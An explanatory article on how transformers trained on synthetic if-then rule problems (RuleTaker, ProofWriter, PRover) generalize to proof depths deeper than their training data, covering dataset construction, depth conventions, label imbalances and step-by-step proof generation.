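# Generalization to unseen proof depths in transformers trained on rule reasoning

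## Proof depth and how a test of unseen depths is built

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Since 2020, researchers have trained transformers on a small, exactly defined task, which is to decide whether a statement follows from facts and if-then rules given in simple English. The facts and rules change from problem to problem, so a model cannot answer from memory. Some statements follow from a single rule, while others need a chain in which the conclusion of one rule serves as a condition of the next. The depth of a proof is roughly the length of this chain. To test generalization to unseen depths, researchers train a model only on short chains and then give it longer ones. The model should cope if it has learned the procedure, but not if it has learned only what short problems tend to look like.

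Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) gave the task its usual form in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. Their datasets and models are called RuleTaker. A RuleTaker model trained on proofs of depth 3 or less answered 97.6% of depth-5 questions correctly. Much of the later work debates what that accuracy measures, which depends on how researchers count depth and build the test.

### Facts, rules and queries

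A fact states something outright, such as "Bob is big". A rule has the form A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B, with one or more conditions joined by ∧ ("and") and a single conclusion B. Logicians call this a Horn rule (more exactly, a definite clause). Because the conclusion is never "B or C", a prover never has to split a problem into cases. Facts and rules together make a theory, and the query is the statement to decide. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines "provable" recursively: a query is provable if the theory states it as a fact, or if some rule concludes it and all of that rule's conditions are provable.

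RuleTaker rules may also contain "someone" or "something", which stands for any individual in the theory, and half of the theories allow "not".

Here is a theory small enough to work by hand. It has two facts, that Ada is young and that Ada is kind, and seven rules about her:

- R1: young → quick
- R2: kind → calm
- R3: quick ∧ calm → wise
- R4: wise → glad
- R5: rich ∧ wise → famous
- R6: lucky → rich
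- R7: tall → famous

Forward chaining applies every rule whose conditions already hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In round 1, R1 and R2 apply, so Ada is quick and calm. R3 has to wait, because its conditions did not hold when the round began. Round 2 adds that she is wise, and round 3 that she is glad. In round 4 nothing happens: R5 lacks "rich", R6 lacks "lucky", R7 lacks "tall". The proof that Ada is glad, read from the query down to the facts, is a tree:

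```
glad                        depth 3
└─ by R4 from wise          depth 2
   └─ by R3 from
      ├─ quick              depth 1
      │  └─ by R1 from young   (fact, depth 0)
      └─ calm               depth 1
         └─ by R2 from kind    (fact, depth 0)
```

The proof depth of a statement is the number of successive rule applications on the longest branch of its shallowest proof. This tree uses four rules but has depth 3, because R1 and R2 are on separate branches. If the theory also contained the rule young → glad, the depth of "glad" would drop to 1, because only the shallowest proof counts, even if a longer one exists. For any provable statement, depth equals the round in which forward chaining first derives it.

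Proof depth also depends on which inference steps are allowed. A reasoner that can merge rules before applying them to facts, for example by combining R3 and R4 into quick ∧ calm → glad, can use a shorter chain. This is called rule composition. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) gives the example of a chain of five one-condition rules. With ordinary rule application alone, all five steps are unavoidable. When rules can also be merged, the same goal has 42 minimal proofs, and no step is common to all of them. The paper also proves that allowing extra kinds of steps can lower a statement's depth but never raise it. "Depth 5" therefore means five rounds of applying rules to facts, and a neural network may take a different number of steps to reach the same conclusion.

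### When nothing proves the query

No chain of rules shows that Ada is famous. Under the closed-world reading, anything that can't be proved from the theory is false, so "Ada is famous" is false and "Ada is not famous" is true. Under the open-world reading, the answer is "unknown", and "false" would require a proof that Ada is not famous. RuleTaker uses the closed-world reading. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) introduced a successor to RuleTaker that comes in both versions, along with a model that writes out proofs.

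In closed-world reasoning, adding a fact can remove a conclusion when rules contain "not". A condition such as "Ada is not rich" holds if nothing proves that she is rich, a convention called negation as failure. If we add the fact that she is lucky, R6 implies that she is rich, and any conclusion that depended on her not being rich no longer holds. Clark and colleagues admit that this convention can conflict with common sense. Given only the rule that a car without gas does not work, their system concludes that the car does not work, because nothing proves that it has gas.

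What is the depth of a query that has no proof? There is no shallowest proof to measure, so the answer depends on which failed search one has in mind. Clark and colleagues search backward from the query. They look for rules that would conclude it, then for rules that would supply the missing conditions, and so on. In each failed attempt they take the shallowest branch that breaks off, and if there are several attempts they keep the deepest of these values. Zhang and colleagues follow the same convention. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, instead take the round at which forward chaining runs out of new conclusions. For Ada the two conventions come apart as soon as the query is unprovable:

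| Query | Provable | Depth by backward search | Depth by forward chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is wise | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Ada is glad | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Ada is famous | no | 2 | 3 |
| Ada is rich | no | 1 | 3 |
| Ada is tall | no | 0 | 3 |

"Famous" gets a 2 in the backward column because the attempt through R5 fails two rules back, at "lucky", while the attempt through R7 fails after one. "Tall" gets a 0 because no rule concludes it, so a backward prover can reject it immediately, while a forward prover must first derive everything it can. Both conventions are valid, but a "depth-2" bucket built with one holds different unprovable queries from a bucket built with the other. Tafjord and colleagues avoid the issue in their regenerated data by putting unprovable questions under "N/A". Vompa and Tammet had a practical reason for their choice. In random theories with backward-balanced depths,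 the unprovable queries still came mostly from theories that forward chaining exhausts quickly, which gave models a shortcut for predicting the label.

### What depth leaves out

Proof depth is separate from problem size. Adding ten facts about Ada's shoes would lengthen the text without changing the depth. Zhang and colleagues limit size and depth separately, using 5 to 30 predicates (their word for basic statements such as "Alice is happy"), up to four times as many rules as predicates, and depths from 0 to 6. Vompa and Tammet train their models on problems with at most 30 predicates and a depth of at most 6, then test them with double the number of predicates, double the depth, or both.

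Proof depth and theory size tend to increase together, since a depth-5 proof needs at least five rule applications and random theories with more rules tend to have more consequences. A fair comparison therefore holds one fixed. Juran and colleagues did this by testing gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, on problems with fewer than 15 premises. Accuracy was 58% on problems with up to seven unavoidable steps, meaning steps that occur in every proof, and 17% on problems with thirteen or more. This measure is related to depth but not identical to it. The result still shows that long chains are hard for a reason other than long inputs.

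In ProofWriter, these related measures nearly coincide. Juran and colleagues audited 300 of its depth-5 questions and found that the smallest proof had 5.05 steps on average, of which 4.74 were unavoidable. Side branches like the one in Ada's proof must therefore be uncommon there, and the depth label is accurate. In FLD×2, another synthetic collection, problems labelled depth 5 had shallowest proofs only 2.38 levels deep on average under the audit's inference rules. ProofWriter has a different weakness, which is that its proofs leave 85–90% of the facts in a theory unused.

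Nesting is also different from proof depth. A formula such as p → (q → (r ∧ s)) has connectives inside connectives, and some studies call the number of levels its depth. But if the theory states that formula as a fact, its proof depth is 0. RuleTaker rules are flat, each with a list of conditions and a conclusion, and all of the difficulty comes from how the rules chain together.

### How RuleTaker makes its questions

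Clark and colleagues begin with a random theory of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, where each rule has one or two conditions. Half of the theories concern people and their attributes ("Alan is rough"), and the other half add relations between animals ("the cat chases the dog"). For each theory, the generator first picks a few names and attributes from larger pools, because otherwise the rules would seldom share a term and few would connect.

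A conventional reasoner then runs forward chaining to the end and records every implication with its proofs. It rejects theories that contradict themselves or have negations that depend on each other in a circle. If no implication reaches the target depth, the generator discards the theory and draws another.

For a theory with target depth d, the generator creates one true and one false question at each depth from 0 to d. The true question states a conclusion proved at that depth, and the false one negates a conclusion proved at that depth. The generator then adds an equal number of questions from statements the theory doesn't prove, which count as false under the closed-world assumption. It leaves half of these unchanged and negates the other half to make them true. Each theory yields up to 4(d + 1) questions, half of them true. Templates turn the logic into English, for example "If someone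 is young and round then they are kind" or "All rough people are green". No theory appears in more than one of the training, development and test portions.

Clark and colleagues built five such sets of about 100,000 questions each, now usually called D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5. The number is the greatest depth of any question in the set, and each set also includes shallower questions. The test questions come from D5, which they called DMax.

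True and false answers are balanced over a whole dataset, but provable and unprovable questions are not balanced at each depth. *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts for D5. At every depth, the training portion has 6,762 questions where the theory proves the statement or its opposite. The number of questions where it proves neither falls from 14,597 at depth 0 to 225 at depth 5. In the test portion, only 69 of the 2,003 depth-5 questions are of that kind. This follows from the convention for assigning depths to unprovable questions, because backward searches that fail tend to fail early. The depth-5 score therefore barely measures whether a model can recognize that a long search has failed.

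### Why deep proofs are rare

A generator that samples theories at random would produce hardly any deep questions. For a statement to have depth 5, some rule must conclude it from conditions that include at least one of depth 4, which must in turn depend on one of depth 3, and so on, and the theory must contain no shorter proof. Each additional level makes this less likely. Vompa and Tammet counted proof depths in randomly sampled theories and found that the counts fell exponentially with depth, with a linear fit to their logarithms giving an R² above 0.99. The pattern held when they fixed every theory at 30 predicates, 30 rules and 3 facts, so variation in problem size does not explain it.

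In a ProofWriter side task, the model must name a missing fact that would make an unprovable statement provable. Tafjord and colleagues did not balance the proof depths for this task, and deeper proofs are much rarer in the test data built from D3 theories. There, 4,813 missing facts complete a proof of depth 1, 688 a proof of depth 3, and 19 a proof of depth 5.

A model could ignore deep proofs and still score close to perfect on unbalanced data, so researchers balance by depth. RuleTaker draws its provable questions evenly from each depth. Zhang and colleagues sample 80,000 problems at every depth from 0 to 6, and Vompa and Tammet take 50,000 for every combination of depth and label. However, the deep problems come from unusual theories, because requiring an implication of depth 5 selects theories that have many implications.

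### Train on D3, test on D5

The standard experiment trains a model on D3 and tests it on D5. The greatest depth on which a model learned to answer questions, here 3, is its training horizon, and anything deeper is unseen. Names, attributes, sentence templates, rule format and size limits all stay the same, which makes this a much gentler test than a change of subject or wording. Two things change. Questions now go to depth 5, and the theories themselves are richer. The statistics that Tafjord and colleagues give for the closed-world ProofWriter sets, regenerated from the RuleTaker recipe with some errors around negation repaired, show by how much:

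| Set | Theories | Deepest question | Mean implications per theory | Deepest implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 27,020 | 0 | 1.0 | 8 |
| D1 | 12,965 | 1 | 1.9 | 6 |
| D2 | 9,138 | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| D3 | 7,067 | 3 | 5.1 | 7 |
| D5 | 4,935 | 5 | 9.8 | 10 |

The last column shows that D3 theories contain implications up to depth 7 (6 in the open-world version), because the generator sets a minimum depth but no maximum. A model trained on D3 has therefore read some theories with chains longer than any in the D5 questions, but it has never been asked about the conclusions at the end of those chains. Only the depth of the questions is new to it at test time. The table gives only maximum depths, so it doesn't show how common such theories are, but given the exponential decay they are probably rare.

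The richer theories in the D5 test could cause errors of their own, but the test also asks questions of depths 0 to 3 about the same theories. If a model does well on those and badly at depths 4 and 5, the theories alone cannot explain the errors. Because the test includes these shallower questions, its overall score is a poor measure of generalization to unseen depths. Depths 4 and 5 make up 4,137 of the 20,181 test questions that Qu and colleagues count, about a fifth, so a model trained on D3 can fail many of them and still score well overall. The test also goes only two steps beyond the maximum training depth, whereas Vompa and Tammet train up to depth 6 and test up to depth 12.

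### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and researchers can train a simple readout, called a probe, to test what information a hidden state contains.

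Each layer typically applies attention and then a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. For a token t, it gives every visible token s a weight proportional to exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d), where qₜ and kₛ are vectors with d entries computed from the hidden states of t and s. It then uses these weights to add to t a weighted sum of other vectors computed from the visible tokens. (qₜ is called a "query vector", which is unrelated to the query of a logic problem.) A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, so only attention can combine information from different tokens. To conclude that Ada is wise, a model must use attention to combine "quick", "calm" and the rule that joins them.

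A forward pass is one run through all of a transformer's layers. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, but an ordinary transformer has the same number of layers however deep the proof is. A model that answers directly must produce its answer in a single forward pass, while one that writes intermediate conclusions runs a new pass for every token and can use its earlier conclusions as if they were facts.

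The models in this literature differ in which tokens can attend to which. In an encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, every token attends to every other. RuleTaker is a version of RoBERTa that reads the theory and the statement together and computes one number from the final hidden state of a marker at the start of the input; a number above zero means "true". A decoder, the design of most current language models, produces text one token at a time, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The order of the sentences then matters, because the tokens of an early rule cannot attend to a fact stated later. Vompa and Tammet also use decoders, but in some of them, tokens within the problem statement can attend to later tokens in it. ProofWriter builds on T5, an encoder-decoder model with an encoder that reads the problem and a decoder that writes the answer and the proof.

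## True-or-false answers on deeper proofs: the RuleTaker results

For RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues started from RoBERTa-large, a transformer with about 355 million parameters, pretrained on large amounts of English text. They first trained it further on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from exams, because earlier work had found that this makes later training less sensitive to its settings. They then trained a separate copy on each of the five rule datasets, using 70% of the questions in each. The copies have training horizons of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Below, "the depth-2 model" means the copy with a training horizon of 2.

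On new questions from its own dataset, each model scored at least 99.2%. The table shows their accuracy (%) on the shared test, with unseen depths in bold:

| Question depth | Depth-0 model | Depth-1 model | Depth-2 model | Depth-3 model | Depth-5 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | **57.9** | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | **34.3** | **36.8** | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
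| 3 | **20.4** | **23.1** | **71.1** | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | **10.2** | **11.4** | **43.4** | **98.8** | 99.2 |
| 5 | **11.2** | **12.3** | **37.2** | **97.6** | 99.8 |
| All | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

The depth-3 model's accuracy drops by about one percentage point on questions two steps deeper than any in its training data. The depth-2 model's accuracy falls to 37.2%, which is worse than guessing, and the two models trained on the shallowest proofs score far lower still.

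### Why shallow models score below chance

A model has to be systematically wrong to get 10% on a true-or-false test. Clark and colleagues explain in a footnote that most of the deep questions are provable, but the depth-0 model has learned to treat every fact as false unless the theory states it. Suppose a theory proves in four steps that Bob is green. The model answers "false" to "Bob is green" and "true" to "Bob is not green", and both answers are wrong. If nothing proved that Bob is green, the same answers would both be correct.

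Beyond depth 0, then, a model that only looks up facts should score exactly the percentage of questions that are unprovable. Picco, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Unification for Logic Reasoning over Natural Language*, counted those questions, and the match is close. Their own model shows the opposite bias. The Neural Unifier joins two copies of BERT, a smaller relative of RoBERTa. One copy learns to check stated facts and then stays fixed, while the other learns, from depth-2 questions alone, to turn a query into a vector that the first can check. All figures are percentages:

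| Depth | Unprovable questions | Accuracy of depth-0 RuleTaker | Provable questions | Accuracy of Neural Unifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 100 | 30.8 | 34.4 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 33.6 | 34.3 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 20.4 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 96.6 | 95.0 |

Most of RuleTaker's apparent decline with depth, and of the Neural Unifier's apparent improvement, comes from a change in the mix of provable and unprovable questions. Picco and colleagues noticed the imbalance and scored the provable questions separately. The Neural Unifier gets 98.4% of these right at depth 5, and they conclude that it is especially good at provable questions. However, the same results imply that it gets almost no unprovable questions right (about 2% at depth 1), so it seems to treat nearly every question as provable. Its training data contributed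 to this, since only 11.4% of the depth-2 questions were unprovable.

Either bias would show up if the scores were split by whether a question is provable, but not if they were split by "true" and "false", because negated questions spread the errors over both labels. The split matters for the depth-3 model because assuming that every depth-5 question has a proof would yield 96.6%, only a point below its actual score. Its results on shallower questions about the same theories are evidence against such a blanket assumption, since most questions at depths 0 and 1 are unprovable and the model gets at least 98.5% of them right. But at depth 5, its score shows only that it answered at least about 20 of the 69 unprovable questions correctly.

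### From a training horizon of 2 to 3

The same arithmetic helps explain the jump between the depth-2 and depth-3 models. If the depth-2 model gets every unprovable question right, it must get 64% of the provable ones right at depth 3, 38% at depth 4 and 35% at depth 5. Those figures are higher if it misses some unprovable questions. So it finds some longer proofs, though it misses most of them at depths 4 and 5. The depth-3 model gets at least 97% of the provable questions right at both of its unseen depths.

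Clark and colleagues report that generalization improves with training depth, but they don't explain why it improves so abruptly. One possible reason is the structure of the proofs. In a depth-2 proof, each rule either starts from stated facts or ends at the query. Depth 3 is the first depth with a middle rule, which uses a conclusion derived by one rule to derive a conclusion used by another. A network could learn depth 2 as two separate steps, but training on middle rules may lead it to learn a step it can repeat. This is a conjecture that the RuleTaker experiments don't test.

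D3 theories also have more implications on average than D2 theories, and D2's depth limit applies only to provable questions. Picco and colleagues found 429 D2 training questions labelled depth 3, 4 or 5, none of them provable. These make up 0.6% of the training questions, so they probably matter little, but they do train the model to wrongly treat deep queries as unprovable.

Retraining gives a rough idea of how stable the jump is. Picco and colleagues trained BERT-base on the RuleTaker data, while Bao, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language*, trained RoBERTa-large again:

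| Model | Training horizon | Depth 3 (%) | Depth 4 (%) | Depth 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, Clark and colleagues | 2 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, Bao and colleagues | 2 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 45.2 |
| BERT-base, Picco and colleagues | 2 | 72.4 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, Clark and colleagues | 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, Bao and colleagues | 3 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 85.6 |

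The second RoBERTa run also shows the jump, but its score is not near-perfect. Unseen depths don't explain all of the shortfall, because even the model that Bao and colleagues trained up to depth 5 gets only 93.3% there. The jump is much smaller for BERT in Clark and colleagues' comparison, with accuracy over all test questions rising from 90.6% to 95.3%, compared with 83.9% to 98.9% for RoBERTa.

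Training with extra information about proofs also narrows the gap. *PRover* (2020) trained RoBERTa-large to predict both the answer and which facts and rules form the proof. When trained on questions with proof depths up to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the model's answer accuracy on the full test was 68.7%, 73.7%, 89.6% and 98.6%. Looking up facts alone would score about 52%, so even the model trained only at depth 0 did more than look up facts. There are no answer scores by depth for these runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from longer proofs.

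Two other datasets show no such threshold. On CONCEPTRULES V2, a larger collection of rule problems, Bao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on depth-1 questions only, and it scored 98.7% at depth 3. The model may have learned to chain rules without being trained to, or the questions may have an easier route to the answer, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *RuleBert* (2021) used rules that hold only with a certain probability and scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. At depth 5, F1 was 0.496 with a training horizon of 2, 0.703 with 3 and 0.744 with 5. The label artefact has the opposite effect here. The depth-0 model's F1 rises from 0.264 at depth 1 to 0.552 at depth 5, because long chains of uncertain rules often make the correct answer "false".

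### PARARULE-Plus

Bao and colleagues also built PARARULE-Plus because RuleTaker has so few deep questions. It contains nearly 400,000 questions, about 100,000 at each depth from 2 to 5, so it has more deep questions than RuleTaker but the same maximum depth. When they added it to training data with depths up to 2, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 77.1% at depth 3 and from 45.2% to 66.1% at depth 5. Because the added data include depths 3 to 5, this is no longer a test of unseen depths.

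It may not measure the effect of deeper training alone, either. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) reports that in the original PARARULE-Plus, every true question has the form "A is B" and every false one "A is not B", so a model can score 100% by checking for "not". In RuleTaker, this cue works for most provable questions and fails for most unprovable ones, so a model that learned it would score higher on deep questions and lower on shallow ones. Bao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Accuracy rose 21 points at depth 5 but fell from 94.3% to 87.7% at depth 1 and from 93.3% to 86.8% at depth 2. They didn't check whether the cue was responsible.

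Later RuleTaker scores often don't test generalization to unseen depths. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) reports 97.6% for a model that reuses its layers. That matches Clark and colleagues' depth-5 result, but it is an overall accuracy on 3,000 questions, with no separate score for unseen depths.

### Does the answer depend on the proof?

Clark and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their model is "reasoning" and what that would mean for a neural network. They claim that it reliably emulates the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner. They also tested whether the model's answers change when the proof no longer holds.

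The test used theories without negation, where removing a sentence can never make anything new provable. For 5,904 provable statements, the researchers removed each sentence of the theory in turn, producing 113,978 altered problems. A sentence is critical if every proof of the statement uses it. Among statements the model had originally judged true, removing a critical sentence changed the answer to "false" 81% of the time. The answer stayed "true" over 99% of the time when the removed sentence was irrelevant.

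So the model uses the right sentences, but it still answers "true" in 19% of the cases where the proof no longer works. This may be because the training data contains few examples where a proof almost works. The results pool all depths, so they don't show whether answers depend on the proof as much at unseen depths as at familiar ones.

The same test can crudely explain an answer by listing the sentences whose removal flips it. This list exactly matched the critical sentences for over 70% of the statements. *PRover* repeated the test and got exact matches for 74.5% of statements with RuleTaker and 78.1% with its own model. It also argues that the method breaks down when theories contain negation, and that a list of sentences doesn't show how they chain together.

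In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to fool the model by deleting sentences, negating the question, or replacing a fact with a rule that derives it from other facts. A symbolic solver worked out the correct answer to each altered problem. These attacks fooled a trained RoBERTa-large 28.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for random edits. The rate fell to 10.0% when the network could not delete sentences. The attacks often changed a large part of the theory, so they tested the model on unfamiliar-looking problems as well as on broken proofs. *RobustLR* (2022) found a similar weakness using its own rule problems. RoBERTa-large was nearly perfect on held-out questions but had an average F1 of 0.39–0.52 on sets that perturb the logic.

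Accuracy also drops sharply when the problems come from a different generator. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, sampled RuleTaker-style problems from a region where a random set of rules is about equally likely to be consistent or contradictory, which tends to make problems hard for conventional solvers. A RoBERTa trained on RuleTaker scored 98.7% on the standard test and 59.6% on the new one, where guessing gives 50%. These problems can force a solver to try a value and backtrack, which ordinary RuleTaker problems almost never do. The result therefore weakens any claim that the model learned general deduction, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles longer chains of simple rules.

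### Other networks and scrambled words

Clark and colleagues also trained two networks that are not full transformers. ESIM reads text with a recurrent network, which processes words in order, and DECOMP compares words in the theory and the statement through attention. After training up to depth 3, they scored as follows:

| Network | Questions up to depth 3 (%) | Questions up to depth 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
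| RoBERTa | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| BERT | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| ESIM | 84.2 | 79.6 |
| DECOMP | 57.8 | 57.4 |

DECOMP was a check that the questions aren't trivial, and it scores barely above chance. ESIM scores 80.0% on the second test when trained up to depth 5, so the missing depths lower its accuracy very little, although it never does the task very well. With depth-0 training, RoBERTa, BERT and ESIM all score 53.5% on that test, close to what look-up alone would give.

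RoBERTa and BERT were also pretrained on far more text. To see how much this helps, Clark and colleagues replaced each word in D3 with a random word, using the same substitute every time the word appeared. This destroys the grammar but preserves the pattern of repeated terms that a prover needs. RoBERTa scored 83.3% after training on the scrambled text, against 99.3% on the original. Pretraining on English evidently makes the task easier to learn, though RoBERTa can learn much of it from nonsensical sentences. The comparison covers only depths up to 3, so it doesn't show whether scrambling also hurts generalization to unseen depths.

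### Hand-written and paraphrased rules

The models were also tested, without further training, on hand-written rules. One set is a classic puzzle about which birds can fly, and four others describe electrical circuits. The bird puzzle has two wordings, with only 40 questions each. All models except the depth-0 one answered every bird question correctly, apart from a single mistake by the depth-5 model. On the largest circuit set, with 4,224 questions, accuracy fell as training depth increased: 97.5% for the depth-1 model, 93.6% for depth 2, 86.0% for depth 3 and 76.7% for depth 5.

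Clark and colleagues traced almost all of these errors to conclusions whose rules had unmet conditions, a pattern that training very rarely included for rules of this form. The mix of questions probably makes the problem more visible. In Picco and colleagues' counts, 62–81% of the hand-written questions beyond depth 0 are unprovable, depending on depth, whereas nearly all the deep questions in RuleTaker's training data have proofs. A model that too often treats statements as provable will therefore do badly on the hand-written questions even if it does well on RuleTaker.

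Accuracy falls more sharply when the text is paraphrased. For a test called ParaRules, crowdworkers rewrote facts and rules in their own words, so that "Alan is rough" might become part of a longer description of Alan. The depth-3 model, with no training on this language, scored 84.5% at depth 0 and 75.7%, 49.3%, 21.7% and 18.3% at depths 1 to 4. The share of unprovable questions again shrinks with depth, which exaggerates the decline. Assuming the model gets all the unprovable questions right, it recognizes only 52% of the reworded facts and proves 39%, 24%, 16% and 15% of the provable statements at depths 1 to 4. The model therefore already has trouble with single sentences, and each further reworded rule gives it another chance to fail. Training on D3 and ParaRules together raised the overall score to 98.8% and the depth-4 score to 90.1%.

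## Writing the proof: all at once or one step at a time

A written proof gives researchers more to check than a true-or-false answer does, because it names the facts and rules behind the answer. It can also help the model reach the answer, but only if the model writes the proof first.

### Assembling a proof from parts

*PRover* predicts a proof as a graph instead of generating it as text. A RoBERTa network encodes the theory and the question, and its hidden states feed three small classifiers. One predicts the answer, another predicts whether each fact or rule belongs in the proof, and the third predicts, for each ordered pair of sentences, whether an arrow runs from the first to the second. An optimization program then selects the most probable set of arrows that forms a connected graph, excluding invalid ones such as an arrow between two facts.

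A proof counts as correct only if the whole graph matches a reference proof. After training up to depth 5, the system answered 99.3% of depth-5 questions correctly, but its proof accuracy fell from 98.4% at depth 0 to 80.5% at depth 3 and 65.1% at depth 5. The errors were often small. On average, the system found six of the seven arrows in a depth-5 proof.

Proof accuracy on the whole test was 79.1% with a training horizon of 3 and 87.1% with a horizon of 5. Answer accuracy hardly changed. *PRover* doesn't break these runs down by depth, but if both versions do equally well up to depth 3, the one with the shorter horizon would get roughly 30% of the proofs right at depths 4 and 5 combined, compared with 69% for the other.

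### One theory, two procedures

For ProofWriter, Tafjord and colleagues trained T5-11B, the version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, to write proofs as text. They label every sentence of the theory so that the proof can refer to it. In the theory about Ada, let F1 be the fact that she is young and F2 the fact that she is kind. In slightly simplified notation, the output for "Ada is glad" would be:

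```
answer = True
proof  = # R4%c1 # R3%c2 & # R1%c3 F1 # R2%c4 F2
with c1: Ada is glad. c2: Ada is wise. c3: Ada is quick. c4: Ada is calm.
```

"R4%c1" means that rule R4 yields conclusion c1. The sign "#" attaches a rule to the proof of its conditions, and "&" joins the proofs of two conditions. Because each sign comes before the things it connects, the notation needs no brackets. If the query has no proof, the model writes "None".

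The all-at-once model writes this entire output in one go, starting with the answer. It therefore answers directly and cannot draw on the written proof. The proof also runs backward from the query, so the model has to choose R4 before it has written that Ada is wise. It writes the intermediate conclusions only at the end.

The iterative model doesn't look at the query while it derives conclusions. It reads the theory and writes one new implication that follows from a single rule, along with the one-step proof. A program adds this implication to the theory as a new sentence and runs the model again. For Ada, the process could go like this:

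1. From F2 and R2, the model writes "Ada is calm", which becomes F3.
2. From F1 and R1, it writes "Ada is quick", which becomes F4.
3. From F3, F4 and R3, it writes "Ada is wise", which becomes F5.
4. From F5 and R4, it writes "Ada is glad", which becomes F6.
5. No rule yields anything new, so it writes "None" and the process stops.

This is forward chaining that derives one conclusion at a time instead of a whole round. The program then searches the derived sentences for the query. The answer is "true" if it finds the query and "false" if it finds the negation. If it finds neither, the closed-world or open-world convention determines the answer. To get the full proof, the program traces F6 back through the earlier steps, so the proof contains only steps that the model generated.

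To make the training data, Tafjord and colleagues take a similar sequence for each theory and split it into single steps. Ada's theory would supply five examples. The implications are in random order, except that each one comes after those it depends on.

### Results from depth 3 to depth 5

The all-at-once model learned from D3 questions. The iterative model learned from the D3 theories and about a fifth of the theories in D0, D1 and D2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and proofs on the closed-world D5 test, with unseen question depths in bold:

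| Question depth | Answers, all at once | Answers, iterative | Proofs, all at once | Proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof exists | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | **95.4** | **99.7** | **69.9** | **88.9** |
| 5 | **72.9** | **98.9** | **27.4** | **87.8** |

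The all-at-once model writes better proofs than the iterative model at depths seen in training, but its accuracy falls sharply at greater depths. The open-world results follow the same pattern. At depths 4 and 5, 71.4% and 35.1% of all-at-once proofs are correct, compared with 96.5% and 86.4% of iterative proofs. Strict scoring explains only a small part of the drop. An all-at-once model trained on depths up to 5 gets 89.3% of the closed-world depth-5 proofs exactly right, so these proofs are not too long or complicated for the model to write.

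Answer accuracy falls less than proof accuracy on deeper questions. At depth 5, the all-at-once model answers 72.9% of closed-world questions and 93.7% of open-world questions correctly, so it gives the right answer with a wrong proof on at least 45% of the closed-world questions and 58% of the open-world questions. T5-large, a version with 770 million parameters, answers more of the closed-world depth-5 questions correctly (92.3%) but proves fewer (12.4%). Its correct answers may come from a computation in its layers that it cannot write out, or from a shortcut, and these scores don't show which.

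About half of the closed-world depth-5 proofs that counted as correct failed a check of their individual steps. Tafjord and colleagues checked each step by giving the model only the facts and rule it had cited and asking whether the stated conclusion followed. Only 13.8% of all closed-world depth-5 proofs were both correct and verified this way. The model answers such one-rule questions almost perfectly, so a failed check usually means that the proof cites the right sentences but states a wrong intermediate conclusion. With a training horizon of 5, all of the correct depth-5 proofs passed.

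The same contrast appears when there is no query and the model must list everything that follows from a theory. The all-at-once model's lists were exactly right for 92.5% of theories from D0 to D3 but only 44.6% of D5 theories, while the iterative model's were exactly right for 98.8% and 93.9%. The all-at-once lists were usually close, with an F1 of 94.5% on D5, but one missing or false implication makes a list wrong. The iterative model also did better on the hand-written bird and circuit rules, with 97.0% of its proofs correct, compared with 84.5% for an all-at-once model trained up to depth 5.

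### Why single steps carry over

For the iterative model, a deep proof is a series of depth-1 problems. Once "Ada is wise" is part of the input, deriving "Ada is glad" takes one rule and one stated sentence, as in training. Inputs get longer, because D5 theories have up to 21 implications and D3 theories have at most 16, but each step stays the same size. The all-at-once model has to write a proof that is longer and more deeply nested than any it saw in training.

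This isn't a perfectly clean test of unseen depths, though, because the iterative model almost certainly practised some steps beyond depth 3. Its training sequences continue until a theory has no implications left, including any that lie deeper than the D3 questions. The all-at-once model never had to write such deep proofs. Tafjord and colleagues don't report how many of these deeper steps the training sequences included.

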